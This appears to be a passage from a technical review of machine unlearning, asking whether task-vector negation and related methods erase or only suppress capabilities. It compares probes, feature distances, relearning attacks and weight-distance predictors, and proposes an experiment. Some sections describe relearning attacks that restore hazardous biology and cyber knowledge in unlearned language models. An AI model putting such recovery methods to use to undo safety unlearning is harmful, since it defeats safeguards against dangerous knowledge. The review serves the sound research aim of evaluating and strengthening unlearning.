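High probe accuracy also doesn't mean that the network ever learned about trees. Any image classifier has features for green patches, vertical edges and leafy textures, and a probe may be able to build its own tree detector from these. A probe result therefore means little without a result from the same probe on a model that never learned the task. Suppose the probe is 92% accurate before the edit, 90% after it, and 85% on a model that never saw trees. Training on trees then contributed seven points, and the edit removed two of them.

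A probe can be misleading on its own, as the earlier network with two weights, u and a, shows. The network's feature is u·x. The suppressed version has u = 1 and a = 0, and the version that never learned the task has u = a = 0.01. A probe recovers x exactly from either version by multiplying the feature by 1 or 100, respectively. In a real network, noise would partly hide such a faint feature, but a probe can still amplify a weak signal that the network's later layers could not use.

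Swapping activations avoids this problem. The experimenter runs the original and the edited model on the same input, copies one layer's activations from the edited model into the original, and lets the original finish the computation. If the answer is still right, the edited model works up to that layer and the damage is in later layers. In the two-weight example, copying the suppressed model's feature into the working network gives an output of 1, while copying the feature from the model that never learned gives 0.01. The method relies on both models having their hidden units in the same order, so it suits a model and its edited copy better than an edited model and a retrained reference.

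Pruning sets chosen units or weights to zero. If deleting a few units brings an ability back, those units were blocking a circuit that otherwise still worked. Failing to find such units shows much less, because subtraction may weaken a circuit without adding anything that blocks it, leaving nothing useful to delete. In the suppressed two-weight network, for example, a is already zero, so no deletion can bring the output back.

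Researchers can also compare feature distributions, which requires no extra classifier. They record a late layer's activations for the forgotten images and for the retained ones, then measure how far apart the two sets are. A network that was never trained on trees tends to place pictures of trees among the classes it does know, so the two sets overlap. If the sets are much further apart in an edited network, it still represents the forgotten images as a separate group.

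### Probes and feature distances after negation

The most direct evidence about subtraction is one sentence in an appendix to the Unmerge paper. Tang and colleagues report that a linear probe on frozen features recovers the forgotten classes after every approximate method they tested, including their own. The sentence doesn't list the methods or give accuracies, but the paper's main comparison includes both plain negation and NegMerge.

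This kind of negation is harder because the model could already do the task. To build the task vector, Tang and colleagues trained the finished classifier for five more epochs on the forget images alone, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original classifier. Accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to a few percent or less in the models that had started from pre-trained weights, so the probe was detecting information that no longer showed up in the accuracy score.

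The probe result rules out an edit that removed the features entirely, but it can't distinguish suppression from erasure. The sentence reporting it doesn't compare it with the same probe on the retrained reference. In half of the experiments, both the edited model and the reference started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, and those features alone might be enough to separate kinds of trees. Tang and colleagues are careful to claim only that Unmerge brings outputs and feature distributions closer to those of a retrained model.

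For the feature distributions they do make the comparison. They measured the distance d between forgotten and retained images in the layer before the classifier, and reported

gap = |d(edited) − d(retrained)| / d(retrained)

They measured distance in four ways. Two compare the similarity of pairs within each cloud with the similarity of pairs across the clouds. The third uses only each cloud's mean and spread, and the fourth projects both clouds onto a thousand random lines and compares them along each line. The table shows the average gap over the four measures for models that started from pre-trained weights.

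| | CIFAR-100, trees | TinyImageNet, dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0 |
| Plain negation | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| NegMerge | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained images | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Training on random labels | 1.21 | 4.19 |
| Unmerge, best version | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On CIFAR-100, the classifier had a gap of 0.22 before any edit. Negation therefore left the features about three times as far from the reference as they had been, and even Unmerge didn't improve on the unedited model. On TinyImageNet, the unedited models had gaps between 0.45 and 0.70. Negation ended up in the same range, and Unmerge did much better.

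The figure for negation is ambiguous because the gap doesn't show whether d is above or below the reference. If d is 0.10 in the reference, then both 0.17 and 0.03 give a gap of 0.7. At 0.17 the edited network still sets trees apart, while at 0.03 it mixes them with other classes even more than a network that never learned them. The lower value could occur if the edit blurred the network's features in general, which is plausible because negation lowered ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 8 points. The result for random labels is easier to interpret because its gap is above 1. A distance can't fall below zero, so a gap that large must mean that the forgotten images stand further apart than they do in the reference.

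A small gap doesn't prove removal either. On TinyImageNet models trained from scratch, an older method that projects out the forget set's directions had an average gap of only 0.036. The resulting model still classified 18% of the forgotten images correctly and lost 7 points of accuracy on the test images. The method seems to have matched the reference by making the features worse overall. Unmerge's low gaps are also compatible with the successful probe, since two sets of points in a 2,048-dimensional space can be close by all four measures and still be separable by a plane.

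### Forgetting in the classifier head

A classifier's last layer, or head, gives each class c a score

score(c) = w(c)·h + b(c)

and the network answers with the highest-scoring class. The constant b(c), called the bias, doesn't depend on the image. Lowering it for one class makes the network choose that class less often while the features h stay exactly as they were.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that much apparent forgetting is suppression. They compared seven existing methods for removing a class from image classifiers, on four datasets and three architectures. None of the methods subtracts a task vector. One of them, logit masking, blocks the unwanted answer when the network runs. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, masking gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 59.8% on the others, while a network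 retrained without that class scored 0% and 59.1%. Tang and colleagues likewise found that masking the unedited model matches retraining, both on accuracy and on attacks that guess which images were in the training data.

Several of the other methods have a similar effect, though not by design, because they drive the forgotten class's bias strongly negative. When Hatami and colleagues varied only that bias by hand, accuracy on the class fell substantially.

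A negative bias alone doesn't show suppression, though, because networks lower the bias of any class they rarely see. A retrained network that kept an unused output for trees would probably have a low one too. The more important test is whether the features behind that output also resemble the retrained network's. Hatami and colleagues checked this by comparing how far apart each network places images of different classes. Several unlearning methods preserved more of the forgotten class's structure in the deep layers than retraining does, and others distorted the classes they were supposed to keep. Traces in the early layers would be less surprising, because the classes share the features there.

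*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) shows the same thing in plots of CIFAR-10 features. After unlearning by current methods, images of the forgotten class still cluster together, although the classifier no longer has a region for them. Projecting a high-dimensional space onto a plot can exaggerate clusters, so the plots suggest this structure remains but don't measure it.

There is reason to expect some of this from negation too, at least in classifiers with a trainable head. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the bias b(c) on one image is the probability the network gives to class c, minus 1 if c is the right answer. Fine-tuning only on trees therefore raises the biases of the tree classes and lowers all the others. Subtracting the resulting vector does the opposite, which makes the network less likely to answer "tree" whatever the image shows. The effect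 will be small if the network was already confident about trees before fine-tuning. Subtracting τ from every layer except the last would show how much of the forgetting depends on this effect.

CLIP, which matches images with captions, has no such biases, so subtracting a task vector from its image encoder has to change the features themselves. The CLIP results are therefore somewhat better evidence of internal change, although that change could still be mostly in the layers near the output.

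Hatami and colleagues propose an edit that acts on the features at several depths. They divide the network into five stages and average the activations for each class at each stage. They then take the part of the forgotten class's average that no combination of the other averages can reproduce. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction q, and they change the next layer's weights W to

W(I − αqqᵀ)

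The next layer's response to any signal along q then falls by a fraction α. To set α, they train a probe to separate forgotten from retained images, subtract chance from its accuracy, double the result, and multiply by the stage number divided by five. A probe accuracy of 95% at the last stage gives α = 0.9, and 70% at the first stage gives 0.08. The early layers therefore barely change, and q can remain in the activations even where the next layer no longer responds to it.

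The edit usually lowers accuracy on the remaining classes only slightly, but the drop can be large. When Hatami and colleagues removed 5% of TinyImageNet's classes at once, a ResNet-18 had 52.1% accuracy on the rest, compared with 53.2% after retraining. A small five-layer network had 34.7%, compared with 54.7% after retraining. The small network may have less room to represent classes separately, so deleting one class's direction would remove more of the other classes' representations.

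### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of what fine-tuning does to an existing ability in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained very small language models on tasks simple enough that they knew which intermediate results to look for. They used ordinary fine-tuning and didn't subtract anything, but their study is relevant to subtraction because τ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights.

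In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, a model first learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b often appeared exactly once more than a. A model that can count a can easily do this by counting a and adding one. They call such a thin addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

After fine-tuning, the models could no longer output the number of a's. When pre-training had included almost no counting of b's and the fine-tuning steps were small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and damaged the new ability to count b's. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers, usually about as accurately as in the pre-trained model. Their accuracy dropped only when a model that had seldom counted b's was fine-tuned with larger steps. In a separate set of models, whose starting weights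 were compiled from a known program with the Tracr software library, the attention layer still focused on the original letter after small-step fine-tuning.

They also trained the models to count a again. Models that had practiced b extensively in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had hardly seen b, which were the most likely to have learned a wrapper, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b but never a needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. The stopping points differ slightly, so the relearning ratios are approximate, but they are between 0.02 and 0.2 for the models with extensive practice on b and around 0.7 for those with little.

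Deleting 15 neurons restored the ability, so it was still in the network, yet retraining it took two thirds as long as learning it from scratch (the second ratio). Gradient descent apparently didn't find the shortcut that a search over neurons found. A relearning ratio near 1 may therefore overstate how safe a model is from someone who can inspect its weights.

Jain and colleagues then studied models that write short children's stories. The models had learned in pre-training to include plot twists on request, and the researchers tried three fine-tuning methods to remove the twists. This time they had the control a probe needs, a model pre-trained on stories without twists. With small steps, none of the methods removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists that the probe could detect. Larger steps removed somewhat more.

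Only the method that combined filtered data with randomisation, one of three tested, reduced twists to the control's level. After the other two, 31% to 69% of stories still had a twist. The table shows how often twists appeared as the researchers retrained the models to write them. A language model judged the stories, and it found twists in 12% of those written by a model that had never been trained on one, which suggests that it made some mistakes.

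| Stories with a twist, % | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists fine-tuned away, smaller steps | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Twists fine-tuned away, larger steps | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never saw twists in pre-training | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

All three models look the same at the start, but the two that had previously learned about twists soon pull ahead of the control. The first reaches 81% in roughly a tenth of the control's steps, though the measurements are too widely spaced to give an exact figure. The second has a clear early lead over the control but ends slightly behind it.

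If fine-tuning on a task usually adds little more than a wrapper to an ability the model already has, then τ consists mostly of that wrapper. Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model would remove the wrapper, while subtracting it from the pre-trained model would add something like the wrapper's opposite and leave the original ability in place. This is an argument by analogy, and the evidence for wrappers is strongest for small models and small fine-tuning steps. But it fits the first-order analysis of negation, in which τ contains little information about how the pre-trained model gets its right answers.

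### Whether internal change predicts recovery

If inspecting a network could predict how easily a capability comes back, researchers could skip relearning experiments. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B with 12 unlearning methods, which did not include task-vector subtraction. ConceptVectors, an earlier benchmark for unlearned language models by Hong and colleagues, tests for localised traces of particular concepts in a model's weights. TRIAGE instead measures where an edit had its effect, and in particular whether it changed the forgotten material more than closely related material that the model should keep.

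Its main measure starts from the sensitivity of each weight. For weight i and a collection of texts,

F(i) = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the loss on one text. A weight has a high value if small changes to it strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. With F as the list of these values, the effect of an edit is

shift = 100% × ‖F(before) − F(after)‖ / ‖F(before)‖

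For a model with two weights whose sensitivities go from 4 and 3 to 4 and 2.5, the shift is 0.5/5, or 10%.

Ataee and Triantafillou compute the shift for the texts to be forgotten, for neighbouring texts from the same field, and for general text. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, they call the edit a "no-op". If the shift for general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts, they call the edit "globally destructive". They call the remaining edits "partially localized" if the texts to be forgotten shift more than their neighbours, and "collateral dominant" otherwise.

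Eleven edited copies of Llama-3.1-8B were then retrained on the lost material, each with the same training budget. The material came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security.

| Edited models | Shift on forget texts, % | Shift on general text, % | Accuracy regained, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op (3) | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed, general ability intact (5) | 6.1 to 7.6 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
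| Globally destructive (3) | 2.8 to 14.2 | 11.4 to 15.3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Across the 11 models, the shift on the forget texts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained (p = 0.03), so the models that had changed most tended to recover most. Among these models, a larger internal change was therefore a sign of less thorough removal.

The correlation is probably weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the eleven models were no-ops that had forgotten almost nothing, so they had almost nothing to regain, and their points at the bottom of the scale contribute heavily to the trend. The amount lost also varied greatly among the other models. DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, had removed only 9% of the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions. Adaptive-RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget texts, had removed 54%, and that model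 regained the most. Dividing the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost would give a fairer comparison.

The destructive edits matter more in practice. Gradient ascent, for example, raised the model's perplexity on general text about a thousandfold. The model regains almost no accuracy on the hazardous questions, so by that measure alone it would wrongly count as one of the most resistant. Measuring perplexity on general text reveals the damage without any retraining. Negation would probably belong with the edits that leave general ability intact, since experimenters choose λ to protect performance on control tasks. All five models in that group recovered to some extent.

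Ataee and Triantafillou note that the shift may reflect removal, suppression or a new route to the same answer, so it can't establish what happened to the knowledge. Gradients also depend on how wrong the model is, so an edit that only lowered the scores of certain answers would change the sensitivities of weights throughout the network. The shift often doesn't match changes in behaviour, either. After DPO, it was 17.8% on neighbouring texts and 7.6% on the forget texts, yet accuracy on neighbouring topics had fallen by only 6.6%. Across all 12 methods, the extra shift on the forget texts was practically unrelated to the extra loss of accuracy there (r = −0.13).

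On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, most methods produced hardly any shift. That could mean the methods failed, or that a model needs to change very little to lose facts it learned in brief fine-tuning.

The relearning test in TRIAGE does not include a comparison model that never learned the hazardous material, so it can't show how much of a 30-point recovery came from knowledge left in the weights and how much any model would have learned from the same retraining.

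## Recovery experiments compared with a retrained model

TRIAGE lacks a retrained model for comparison. Retraining a large language model usually takes too much compute, but a small image classifier trains in a few hours. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used small image classifiers to compare a dozen unlearning methods with a retrained reference. None of the methods subtracts a task vector, so the results apply to negation only by analogy.

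### Forgetting 500 unusual photographs

The original model was a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. The retrained reference started from the same random weights and was trained on the other 49,500 images. Including the other 4,500 aeroplanes was appropriate because the aim was to remove the influence of the 500 pictures, not the concept of an aeroplane.

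The choice of pictures determines whether such an experiment can detect anything. When the forget set held only typical pictures, the retrained reference model classified them almost perfectly before any relearning, because it had been trained on thousands of pictures of similar aeroplanes. An edited model that recovers to 100% accuracy therefore only matches the reference. A random selection gave nearly the same result, because most pictures in a class are typical.

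Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on atypical images, which they chose by published consistency scores. These scores estimate how often networks trained without an image classify it correctly. The retrained reference model got fewer than half of the 500 lowest-scoring aeroplanes right, so a model that gets nearly all of them right must have learned something from those images.

They began with nine existing methods.

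| Method | How it tries to forget |
|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, in alternation |
| SCRUB | Pushes outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set |
| Random relabelling | Gives each forget image a new random label at every step |
| Circuit breakers | Turns the internal activations for forget images away from their original direction |
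| Selective synaptic dampening | Shrinks weights that matter for the forget set, then trains on the retain set |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Trains on the retain set while steadily shrinking all weights |
| L1-sparse | Does the same with a penalty that favours weights of zero |
| Weight attenuation | Halves every weight, then trains on the retain set |
| Weight dropout | Sets a random 20% of weights to zero, then trains on the retain set |

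Each method ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The attack then trained every model for 10 more epochs, about 3,900 steps, on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. The original training ran for 30 times as many epochs, with steps ten times as large. The score was accuracy on forgotten pictures not used in the attack.

### Recovery without any forgotten pictures

Several methods reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 50%, close to that of the retrained model. Training on the retain set alone then brought accuracy back to nearly 100% for models unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling, while the retrained model's accuracy barely changed. The NegGrad+ model also recovered in a longer attack of 300 epochs, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

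The attack used none of the forgotten pictures, so the edited networks must have kept the information in their weights. Recovery takes a few thousand steps for the edited model, while the retrained reference model never reaches the same performance, so the relearning ratio for these methods is close to zero.

Adding forgotten pictures to the attack slightly improved the reference model's accuracy, because training on some atypical aeroplanes helps with others. This effect vanished when Siddiqui and colleagues drew the 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. The reference model's accuracy then stayed very low even with 100 of them in the attack, while many edited models again reached nearly 100%. The methods ranked much the same in both versions of the experiment.

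They also tested TAR, a method designed to make unlearned language models resist later fine-tuning. TAR needs a model that has already been through unlearning, so they applied it after SCRUB and after circuit breakers. It made neither model more resistant.

Membership inference, a common privacy test, would not have revealed any of this. The attack guesses whether an image was in the training data, and chance accuracy is 50%. It was 52.2% accurate on the retrained reference, 51.6% on the SCRUB model, 55.0% on the circuit-breakers model and 94.8% on the random-relabelling model. By this measure SCRUB looks as good as retraining, yet its forgetting disappears after ten epochs of ordinary training.

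### Why ordinary training can undo an edit

It may seem strange that a network can recover pictures it isn't being shown. One possible explanation starts from the loss on the retain set. The original network trained on those images for 300 epochs, so its weights lie near a minimum of that loss. Suppose an edit moves the weights by δ. If the loss is roughly quadratic nearby, a step of plain gradient descent on the retain set changes the displacement to

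(I − ηH)δ

where η is the step size and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. Along a direction with curvature h, each step shrinks the edit by a factor of 1 − ηh. After 3,900 steps, 2% of the edit remains if ηh is 0.001, and 96% remains if ηh is 0.00001. Retain-set training therefore reverses the parts of an edit that hurt the retain set and barely affects the others. If the forgetting came from changes that also hurt the retain set, it goes away with them.

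Another experiment fits this explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set in the attack with CIFAR-10's test images, which the original network had not been trained on, and then with heavily compressed copies of those images. Recovery was somewhat weaker in both cases. The original weights are not at a minimum of the loss on these images, so training on them would move an edited model back toward the original weights less strongly. When the attack included more of the forgotten images, the choice of other images mattered less.

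Rounding the weights to fewer bits did not restore the network's ability to recognize the forgotten pictures, although it can restore forgotten material in language models. Accuracy on the forget set hardly changed until precision fell to around 8 bits, where the whole network collapsed.

### Weight distance and loss barriers as predictors

Some methods resisted recovery better than others. Siddiqui and colleagues tried to predict which ones would, using two properties of the weights: the straight-line distance between the original and edited weights, and a loss barrier on the line between them.

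Random relabelling, SCRUB and circuit breakers were the easiest to reverse, and they had moved the weights only a short distance. Catastrophic forgetting and L1-sparse had moved the weights further and were harder to reverse. Both methods penalise large weights throughout training. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on the retain set did not make the network forget at all.

The barrier results were similar. Accuracy dropped sharply on the path from the original network to the retrained reference, and on the paths to the catastrophic-forgetting and L1-sparse models, but not on the path to the SCRUB model. This fits the quadratic account above, in which a model beyond a barrier has left the region where retain-set training leads back to the original weights.

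The two predictors gave conflicting predictions for CBFT, the connectivity-based fine-tuning of Lubana and colleagues. The version tested raises the loss halfway between the original and edited weights, on both the forget and retain sets, and lowers the retain loss at the edited weights. It omits the original method's invariance loss. CBFT created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted recovery poorly. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance is the more reliable predictor.

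That conclusion is based on about a dozen methods, and much of the evidence against barriers comes from CBFT. But CBFT resisted recovery well on CIFAR-100 when the forget set was pictures of apples. A barrier may therefore be a better sign of resistance on some datasets than on others.

### Moving the weights further on purpose

If distance from the original weights protects against recovery, a method that increases that distance should resist recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues built two such methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set. Across 11 million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 66. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while directly rewarding distance from the original weights.

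Both resisted the attack much better than the existing methods on CIFAR-10. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of Weight Distortion and catastrophic forgetting after different amounts of unlearning. The attack used none of the forgotten pictures.

| Method and epochs of unlearning | Forget set, before attack | Forget set, after attack | Test images, before attack | Test images, after attack |
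|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 84.5 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion, 30 | 53.3 | 60.7 | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

After 100 epochs, catastrophic forgetting and Weight Distortion start the attack with similar scores on the forget set. The attack then raises the score by 24 points for catastrophic forgetting and 13 for Weight Distortion. Even with Weight Distortion, the score ends at 58.6%, while the retrained model's score stays below 50%, so some influence of the forgotten pictures seems to remain.

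The last two columns show that the methods that best resisted the attack had the lowest test accuracy. One epoch of catastrophic forgetting leaves the network almost unchanged, so its test accuracy of 93.8% is a fair estimate of the original network's. Weight Distortion lowers test accuracy by about 8 points, and the attack restores only about half of that loss.

The original training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, and 100 epochs of unlearning took about 2.5 hours, so an owner willing to run all 100 might as well retrain. Weight Distortion is more useful because a single epoch gives nearly the same resistance as 100.

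Results were less clear on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The reference scored 67.5% on the forget set before the attack and 63.5% after it. SCRUB had hardly forgotten anything before the attack, and its score rose from 85.7% to 93.4%. Weight Dist Reg's score fell from 84.4% to 73.9%, so training on the retain set made it forget more, but it still finished 10 points above the reference.

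### Whether distance causes the resistance

As interventions, Weight Dist Reg and Weight Distortion are better evidence than a correlation among existing methods, but they change more than the distance. Noise of that size disrupts features throughout the network, and the training that follows rebuilds only the features useful for the retain set, not those used solely for the forgotten pictures. On this account, the resistance comes from destroying features, and the distance is a by-product.

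Distance alone can't be enough, because a network's weights can move a long way without changing what the network computes. Swapping two hidden units does this, as in the earlier example of networks A and B. So does doubling the weights of a convolutional layer in a ResNet, because the batch-normalisation step that follows cancels the doubling when it rescales the layer's output. Neither change removes a capability, but a distance reward doesn't distinguish such changes from useful ones.

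Weight Dist Reg failed in a way that fits this objection. Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to ResNet-34, which is almost twice as large as ResNet-18, using the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18. The method no longer resisted recovery. The edited network was also more accurate on test images and on the forget set than those in their other experiments, so the edit had disrupted it less. They suspect the settings were wrong for the larger network. Measuring how far the weights had moved would help decide between the explanations.

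However, general damage explains only part of this result. The attack raised the test accuracy of the Weight Distortion models by 3 to 6 points, so these networks could still learn, but they didn't regain most of the forgotten pictures.

Tran and Woo take the disruptive approach further. Part of their method repeatedly mixes the current weights with randomly initialised ones. With enough repetitions, the result is statistically the same as an untrained network. Relearning must then take as much training as starting from scratch, but the network has also lost all its other abilities. The practical question is how well an edit can confine the damage to the forget set.

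To answer this question, an experiment must first separate the effect of distance from the effect of how much the model has forgotten, because a model that starts the attack with a lower score has more to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) shows how to do this for language models. It saves a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, attacks each one separately, and compares checkpoints with nearly identical scores on the forget set. Their recovery still differed, and the paper attributes this to which components of the model's internal representations the edit had changed. A total distance does not show which components changed.

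### The barrier to the retrained reference

An edited model keeps the original's order of hidden units, so a barrier between the two probably reflects a real change. The retrained reference shares only its random starting weights with the original, so its units may need reordering before the two are compared. Siddiqui and colleagues interpolated between these two models and adjusted the batch-normalisation statistics, but describe no step that aligns the units.

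The barrier they found would probably exist even if the forget set were empty, because Frankle and colleagues found barriers between copies trained from the same starting weights on the same data. So a barrier between the original and the reference is not evidence that leaving out 500 pictures changed the mechanism.

The same is true of distance, as Tang and colleagues' weight measurements showed for pre-trained models. When they trained from scratch instead, they measured each network's distance from a retrained reference network as a multiple of the length of the reference's weight vector. The original network's distance was 1.58, and those of two other retrained networks were 1.54 and 1.67.

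### How forgetting develops along the line

Cheng and Amiri studied connectivity in unlearned language models as well as classifiers. The five unlearning methods they applied to language models again leave out negation. One experiment nevertheless resembles it closely. They took a model before and after unlearning and tested models on the straight line between the two:

θ(t) = θ(original) + t·[θ(unlearned) − θ(original)]

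The fraction t plays the part of λ in negation, with the weight change from unlearning in place of −τ.

On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books, the models behaved much like the original over a large part of the line and showed strong forgetting only after the weights had moved past a threshold. Their ability to reproduce passages word for word declined before their ability to answer questions about the content. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

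Recitation may fail before question answering partly because of how the two abilities are measured. Reciting a passage requires many correct words in a row, while an answer may need only a few. If each word has a 0.95 probability of being correct, a 100-word passage is fully correct less than 1% of the time and a three-word answer 86% of the time. MUSE gives partial credit for overlapping words, which reduces this effect. But a uniform weakening of the model's memory could still make recitation fail first, without any change from suppression to removal.

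In Park and Cho's last-layer edit of image models, by contrast, most of the forgetting came in the first half of the edit. Forgetting therefore doesn't always start late along such lines, and its timing would need to be checked for negation in particular. If negation behaves like the methods tested on MUSE, a λ chosen because the model has stopped reciting a text could leave most of the knowledge in place.

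### Connectivity to retraining and resistance to relearning

Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between the weights of unlearned and retrained models, using TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. For most methods, measures of forgetting did not change smoothly between the two models, even where both were about equally useful. The only exception was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model.

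These comparisons are better controlled than the one with ResNet-18 because a TOFU reference and an edited model both start from the same pre-trained weights. A barrier between them is therefore more surprising. However, one of the measures, forget quality, is a p-value, which can change by many orders of magnitude when the model's answers shift a little. A jump in forget quality halfway along the line between the two models could exaggerate a modest difference between them.

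Cheng and Amiri infer from the lack of connection that most unlearning methods work by different mechanisms from retraining. Their relearning experiment also gives a reason not to treat connection as a sign of erasure. NPO was the only method linearly connected to retraining on TOFU, but its removal did not last on another dataset. When they used NPO to remove knowledge about cyber-attacks from a language model and then fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text, the forgetting quickly weakened.

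Averaging several models made the forgetting last longer. The procedure begins with two unlearned models, θ₁ and θ₂, and trains a third set of weights, θ₁₂, to bend a smooth path between them:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

They then take three equally spaced models from the path and average their weights with those of the two endpoints. If the three lie at t = ¼, ½ and ¾, the average is 0.375θ₁ + 0.25θ₁₂ + 0.375θ₂.

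Before any attack, averaging lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 24.1% to 21.5%, compared with 63.7% for the original model. The questions have four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and the difference between them means little. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the averaged model regained markedly less of the forgotten knowledge than the ordinary NPO model, a result Cheng and Amiri present as a plot. The experiment doesn't include a model that never learned the material, so it shows slower recovery but can't establish erasure.

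One proposed explanation for the averaged model's slower recovery is the smoother loss landscape around it. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) supports this explanation with a different technique, which trains the model toward weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Combining this technique with NPO also slowed recovery.

Distance is a less likely explanation here, because an average of several models can't be further from the original than the furthest of them. Unless θ₁₂ was unusually far from the original, averaging improved resistance without moving the weights further. Distance may predict recovery well across very different methods in one classifier but fail to capture what determines recovery within a single method.

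### The missing test of negation

No known experiment in vision or language subtracts a task vector and then compares how the model relearns the capability with how a model that never had it learns it. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, lists robustness and guarantees of forgetting among the open questions about methods that edit weights directly, including task vectors.

Tang and colleagues also compared negation with retraining by running nine membership-inference attacks on their image classifiers. For models that started from pre-trained weights, attack accuracy on the negated model differed from accuracy on the retrained one by an average of 7 percentage points for trees in CIFAR-100 and 26 points for dogs and cats in TinyImageNet. But this measure also counts damage to the retained classes, which was considerable in the TinyImageNet model. Even a small difference would not have shown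 erasure, because SCRUB passed a test of this type and then recovered almost completely.

The closest work to a recovery test of negation involves searching for inputs instead of retraining the weights. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) found that a popular way of removing an artist's style from image generators blocks prompts close to the artist's name, but optimised prompts further away still produce the style. They then trained a small generator of handwritten digits, whose prompt is a list of eight numbers, and tried to remove the digit 0 in two ways. They taught one version to draw other digits when given the prompt for 0. For the other, they fine-tuned the generator on zeros alone, without using the prompt, and subtracted the resulting task vector.

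The prompt is only eight numbers long, so they could try every prompt on a grid. With three values per number there are 3⁸, or 6,561, prompts, and finer grids have many more. On each grid they recorded how often the most successful prompt produced a 0. That rate was lower after subtraction than in either the original or the prompt-based edit.

This is good evidence that subtraction does more than block one route to a concept, but it doesn't rule out suppression, because the weights stayed fixed throughout the search. The suppressed version of the earlier two-weight network also outputs 0 for every input, yet it relearns the task in three steps.

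The case for expecting recovery after negation is therefore indirect. Of the methods Siddiqui and colleagues tested, NegGrad+ is the most similar to negation, because subtracting a task vector resembles gradient ascent, and models unlearned with NegGrad+ recovered. Task vectors are also short, with a length of at most 3.2 in Zeng and colleagues' CLIP models, while the noise in Weight Distortion has a length of about 66 in a smaller network. Distances in different architectures aren't strictly comparable, but negation seems to be one of the methods that move the weights little.

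The quadratic account suggests that training on the retain set should reverse much of the edit made by plain negation, because that edit damages the retained classes. Unmerge is meant to subtract only what those classes don't use, so the same training should reverse less of its edit. These predictions don't cover training on the forgotten material itself.

A direct test is affordable with small classifiers:

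1. Train several networks on CIFAR-100 with the tree classes and several without them.
2. Fine-tune each network that knows trees on trees alone, and subtract the task vector at several values of λ. In some copies, leave the last layer unchanged.
3. Give other copies a random vector of the same length in every layer, the control that Ilharco and colleagues used for accuracy.
4. Retrain all the networks with the same optimiser, first on the retain set alone and then with 10, 100 or more pictures of trees. Count the steps to a fixed accuracy, and repeat with other step sizes.
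5. Teach every network an unrelated new class, to find out whether the edit has slowed learning in general.

This design removes a whole concept. Negation would be hard to add to the experiment on 500 atypical aeroplanes. The original network already classifies all of them correctly, so the task vector would contain little information about how it memorised them.

The test would also help show whether distance itself slows relearning. In negation, the distance from the original weights is exactly λ times the length of τ, so the experimenter controls it. Adding a random vector to a negated model would increase the distance without making the forgetting more specific. If the extra distance slowed the relearning of trees but not of the unrelated class, distance would explain some of the resistance to relearning. If it slowed both equally, the apparent resistance would be due to general damage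 to the model.

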